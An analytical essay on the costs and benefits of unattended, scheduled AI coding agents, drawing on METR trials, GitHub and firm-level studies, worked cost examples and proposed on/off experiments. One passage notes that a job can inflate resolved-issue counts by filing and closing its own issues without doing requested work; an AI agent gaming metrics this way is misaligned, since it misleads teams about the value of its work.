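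Bug-fixing pull requests per developer rose 2.6-fold, faster than pull requests overall. Without data from the issue tracker, He and colleagues couldn't tell whether these fixed old bugs or new ones in AI-written code, so the increase could count for or against the spending. They say their checks don't show the value of the added code.

Most of this was also attended work, in which developers directed the agents. Spotify's background agent is closer to a scheduled job. *1,500+ PRs Later* (Spotify, 2025) describes how the agent began with code migrations, which are large-scale updates that a company has already decided to make, and later took on other tasks. Employees can start a task from a chat message and leave it to run. An interactive agent first helps gather the necessary information, so the coding agent starts with a clearer request than a nightly job might get. The number of pull requests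 shows that people used the system, but it doesn't measure what each change cost or was worth.

### Trials with a developer at the keyboard

Randomised trials are the most reliable way to find out whether AI saves time, but the main ones have tested developers working with AI rather than unattended jobs. METR's 2025 trial randomly allowed or barred AI on each of 246 tasks that 16 experienced open-source developers chose from their own projects. Tasks took 19 per cent longer when AI was allowed (plausible range 2 to 39 per cent). The tools dated from early 2025, so the result is weak evidence about current agents.

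METR began a larger trial in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reported in February that AI cut task time by 18 per cent for developers from the first trial and by 4 per cent for new recruits. Both estimates are uncertain enough that the true effect could be zero.

METR considers even these figures unreliable. Between 30 and 50 per cent of the developers said they had withheld some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One developer completed none of the tasks that had to be done without AI. The trial therefore missed much of the work that AI speeds up most, and METR thinks the true savings are probably larger.

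*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalysed the data and estimated a speedup of 6 per cent overall and 12 per cent for tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially. This is some evidence that people can pick suitable tasks for AI in advance, but a scheduled job that takes the top issue on the list skips that step.

These trials could understate or overstate the savings from a scheduled job. A developer at the keyboard may spend time waiting for the agent, whereas an overnight run takes up no one's working time. But the developer can stop a bad attempt after two minutes, or answer a question before the agent goes in the wrong direction. A trial of scheduled work would have to count the time people spend choosing tasks and reviewing and repairing the results, and leave out the hours when the agent runs alone.

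AI can also speed up work more than it increases the work's value. In a survey published in May, METR (2026) found that respondents' median estimates were a threefold increase in speed but only a 1.4- to 2-fold increase in the value of their work. One possible reason is that people use AI for tasks they would otherwise have considered too unimportant to do. Respondents also estimated that AI had already raised the value of their work 1.3-fold in March 2025, around when METR's first trial found that it slowed developers down. The trial studied a different group and measured speed rather than value, but METR also has doubts about the size of the gains reported in the survey. Its own staff, who knew about the earlier gap between developers' estimates and their measured speed, gave the lowest estimates of any group.

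### From pull requests to finished work

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) covers AI coding tools, including agents that work alone after somebody assigns them a task. It uses data on more than 100,000 GitHub developers and compares each person who adopted a tool with a similar developer from a year earlier. Autocomplete and supervised agents together raised the number of commits by 140 per cent, and adding autonomous agents brought the increase to 180 per cent. The number of releases, or published new versions, rose by only 30 per cent. A developer who used to make ten commits for every release would now make about 22.

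The researchers explain the gap with a model in which each stage of production combines the output of the previous stage with human effort. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, which means that more code is a poor substitute for human effort. A simplified version for one stage, with equal weights chosen for illustration, is:

output = (½ × *A*⁻³ + ½ × *H*⁻³)^(−1/3)

In the model, the amount of code arriving, the human effort available to review and release it, and output all start at 1. If the amount of code doubles and human effort stays the same, output rises by 21 per cent. However much code arrives, output rises by no more than 26 per cent. A nightly job would face a similar limit in a team with no spare review time.

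Releasing more software might not benefit anyone. Demirer and colleagues also looked at four app marketplaces. New apps had been appearing faster in most of them since mid-2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months hadn't risen in any. Many of the extra apps may have been poor, or users may take time to find good ones.

Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, found a similar pattern inside companies. They compared firms before and after adopting coding agents, and used firms that adopted later or not at all to estimate what would have happened anyway. Woodruff (2026), in *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News*, describes Chen and Stratton's November update, which follows firms until August 2026.

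| Effect of adopting agents | August version, 718 firms | November version, 655 firms |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | +30% | +44% |
| Pull requests | +23% | +35.7% |
| Resolved issues | No clear effect, at most +12% | +13.7%, borderline |

Bertram reports the 12 per cent in the August version as an actual increase, but it is the largest increase consistent with the data. The November estimate is slightly above that figure, so agents may be starting to help firms finish more work. The two versions are hard to compare, though, because the set of firms also changed.

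The November update also found no significant change in bug reports per developer, while the time from submitting a pull request to approval rose by 56.1 per cent. Woodruff had argued a few days earlier that teams using AI ship more and break more, but withdrew the claim after reading the paper and now thinks reviewers are catching the bad changes. That would explain why pull requests rose faster than finished work, although some of the extra pull requests may have been for work that no issue requested. The paper has no data on outages, and firms that pay for engineering analytics may be more careful than most.

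Data from the analytics vendor Faros AI are less favourable. According to *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026), Faros found in 2025 that teams with high AI adoption merged 98 per cent more pull requests and completed 21 per cent more tasks, but had 9 per cent more bugs. Bugs per merged pull request therefore fell by about 45 per cent, but measures of how often and how reliably whole organisations delivered software didn't improve.

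All of these studies mix scheduled jobs with other uses of AI, and in most of those uses a person asked for the work. The finding about review applies most directly to nightly jobs, because reviewers have to read a pull request whether a developer or a timer started it. The gains in finished work are harder to apply to scheduled jobs. The number of resolved issues can also be misleading, because a job can raise it by filing and closing its own issues without doing anything that people requested.

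### Neglected repairs and unwanted changes

Supporters of backlog jobs point out that teams leave many worthwhile repairs undone because developers' time is too expensive. GitHub's *Overview of Copilot cloud agent* recommends assigning simple issues to the agent so that people spend less time on them. Suppose a fix is worth $150 to a team and would take a developer two hours, plus a 20-minute review. It would cost $210 by hand, so the team sensibly leaves it in the backlog. The fix becomes worth making if it costs $113 through the job.

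The case for finding flaws early depends on preventing rare events. A scan that costs $5,000 a year, including triage, breaks even if it removes a 5 per cent annual chance of a $100,000 breach. In 19 years out of 20, the team would have had no breach even without the scan, so it would see no return on its money. Curl's hundreds of fixes and the PHP vulnerabilities are evidence that AI can find flaws worth fixing, though people directed much of that work.

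Critics reply that when changes are cheap, teams are tempted to do work they don't need. GitHub, which sells the agent, has joked that developers who learn to use it will "empty the backlog before the coffee cools". Emptying a backlog has little value if most of the issues were still open because nobody cared about them.

Another objection is that merged code needs upkeep. In *Developing a Roadmap to an AI-first Organization* (2026), practitioners who write software for embedded devices warned of an "illusion of productivity", in which early gains give way to higher maintenance costs. They also found current tools less reliable in older or specialised languages such as C, Ada and COBOL, and said the tools may ignore whether a program fits on the device's chip. These are opinions from one field, not measurements, but backlog jobs would often have to change this kind of old code.

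Even a little upkeep can change the result. If each merged change takes ten minutes a year to read, test or update, its upkeep costs $45 over three years. The team needed only half of the merged changes, so upkeep raises the cost of each useful one by $90, from $113 to $203. A job that removes dead code can instead reduce upkeep every year.

Critics also worry that review takes attention from more valuable work, which the reviewer's cost of $90 an hour doesn't capture. If an hour of planned work is worth $200 to the company, each useful change costs about $236. In Chen and Stratton's November update, 82.8 per cent of reviews came from people who already knew the code, so a job is likely to take time from the developers who are hardest to replace. Woodruff also reports Chen and Stratton's estimate that firms spent 22.7 per cent less labour on coding and 43.4 per cent more on review after adopting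 agents. This shows that review took more of people's time, but not that more important work suffered.

Monperrus argues that human review is no longer worth its cost, which would remove the objection about attention. In the first example, ending review would save $660 a month and let in about nine changes that reviewers would have rejected. The saving would disappear if fixing those changes cost more than $75 each on average, or 50 minutes of a developer's time. A faulty spelling correction would probably cost less than that to fix, but one faulty change to a payment system could cost more than years of review.

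### Testing a job by switching it off

A team can compare a month with the job on to a month with it off. The most useful measures are hours spent on review, planned work finished and bugs reported by users. If planned work speeds up when the job is off, the critics are right that the job takes attention away from it. If user requests pile up while the job is off, it was doing something people needed. The team should count each pull request in the month the job opened it, since reviewers may merge it weeks later.

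This comparison works better for costs than for benefits. Suppose people close about 60 issues a month without the job, and the job adds seven useful changes. A monthly total of 60 typically varies by about eight by chance, so the extra seven could easily go unnoticed. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting them, the team would need about 20 months with the job on and 20 with it off.

Assigning individual issues at random gives an answer much sooner. The team could list 100 suitable issues, give a randomly chosen 50 to the job and leave the other 50 to the usual process. After three months, it could ask whoever reported each issue whether the problem had gone away, and total the staff time spent on each group. If the job solved 30 per cent of its issues and people solved 10 per cent of theirs, a test of this size would have about a 70 per cent chance of detecting the difference.

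Jobs that invent their own tasks need a different test, because no one reported the problems they try to fix. Someone who knows the product could read short descriptions of 20 changes from the job and 20 from developers, without being told who made each one, and mark those worth an hour of the team's time. The team could also measure upkeep by recording the time spent fixing each set over the following year.

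Pausing a security scan for a month would show almost nothing about its value, since serious flaws are rare and may go undiscovered for years. The team could instead run the scanner on its code from a year ago and count how many of the vulnerabilities discovered since then the scanner reports. Private code is better for this test, because a model may have learned about fixes to public code in training. The test shows how much earlier the team could have found those flaws and how many false alarms it would have had to read.
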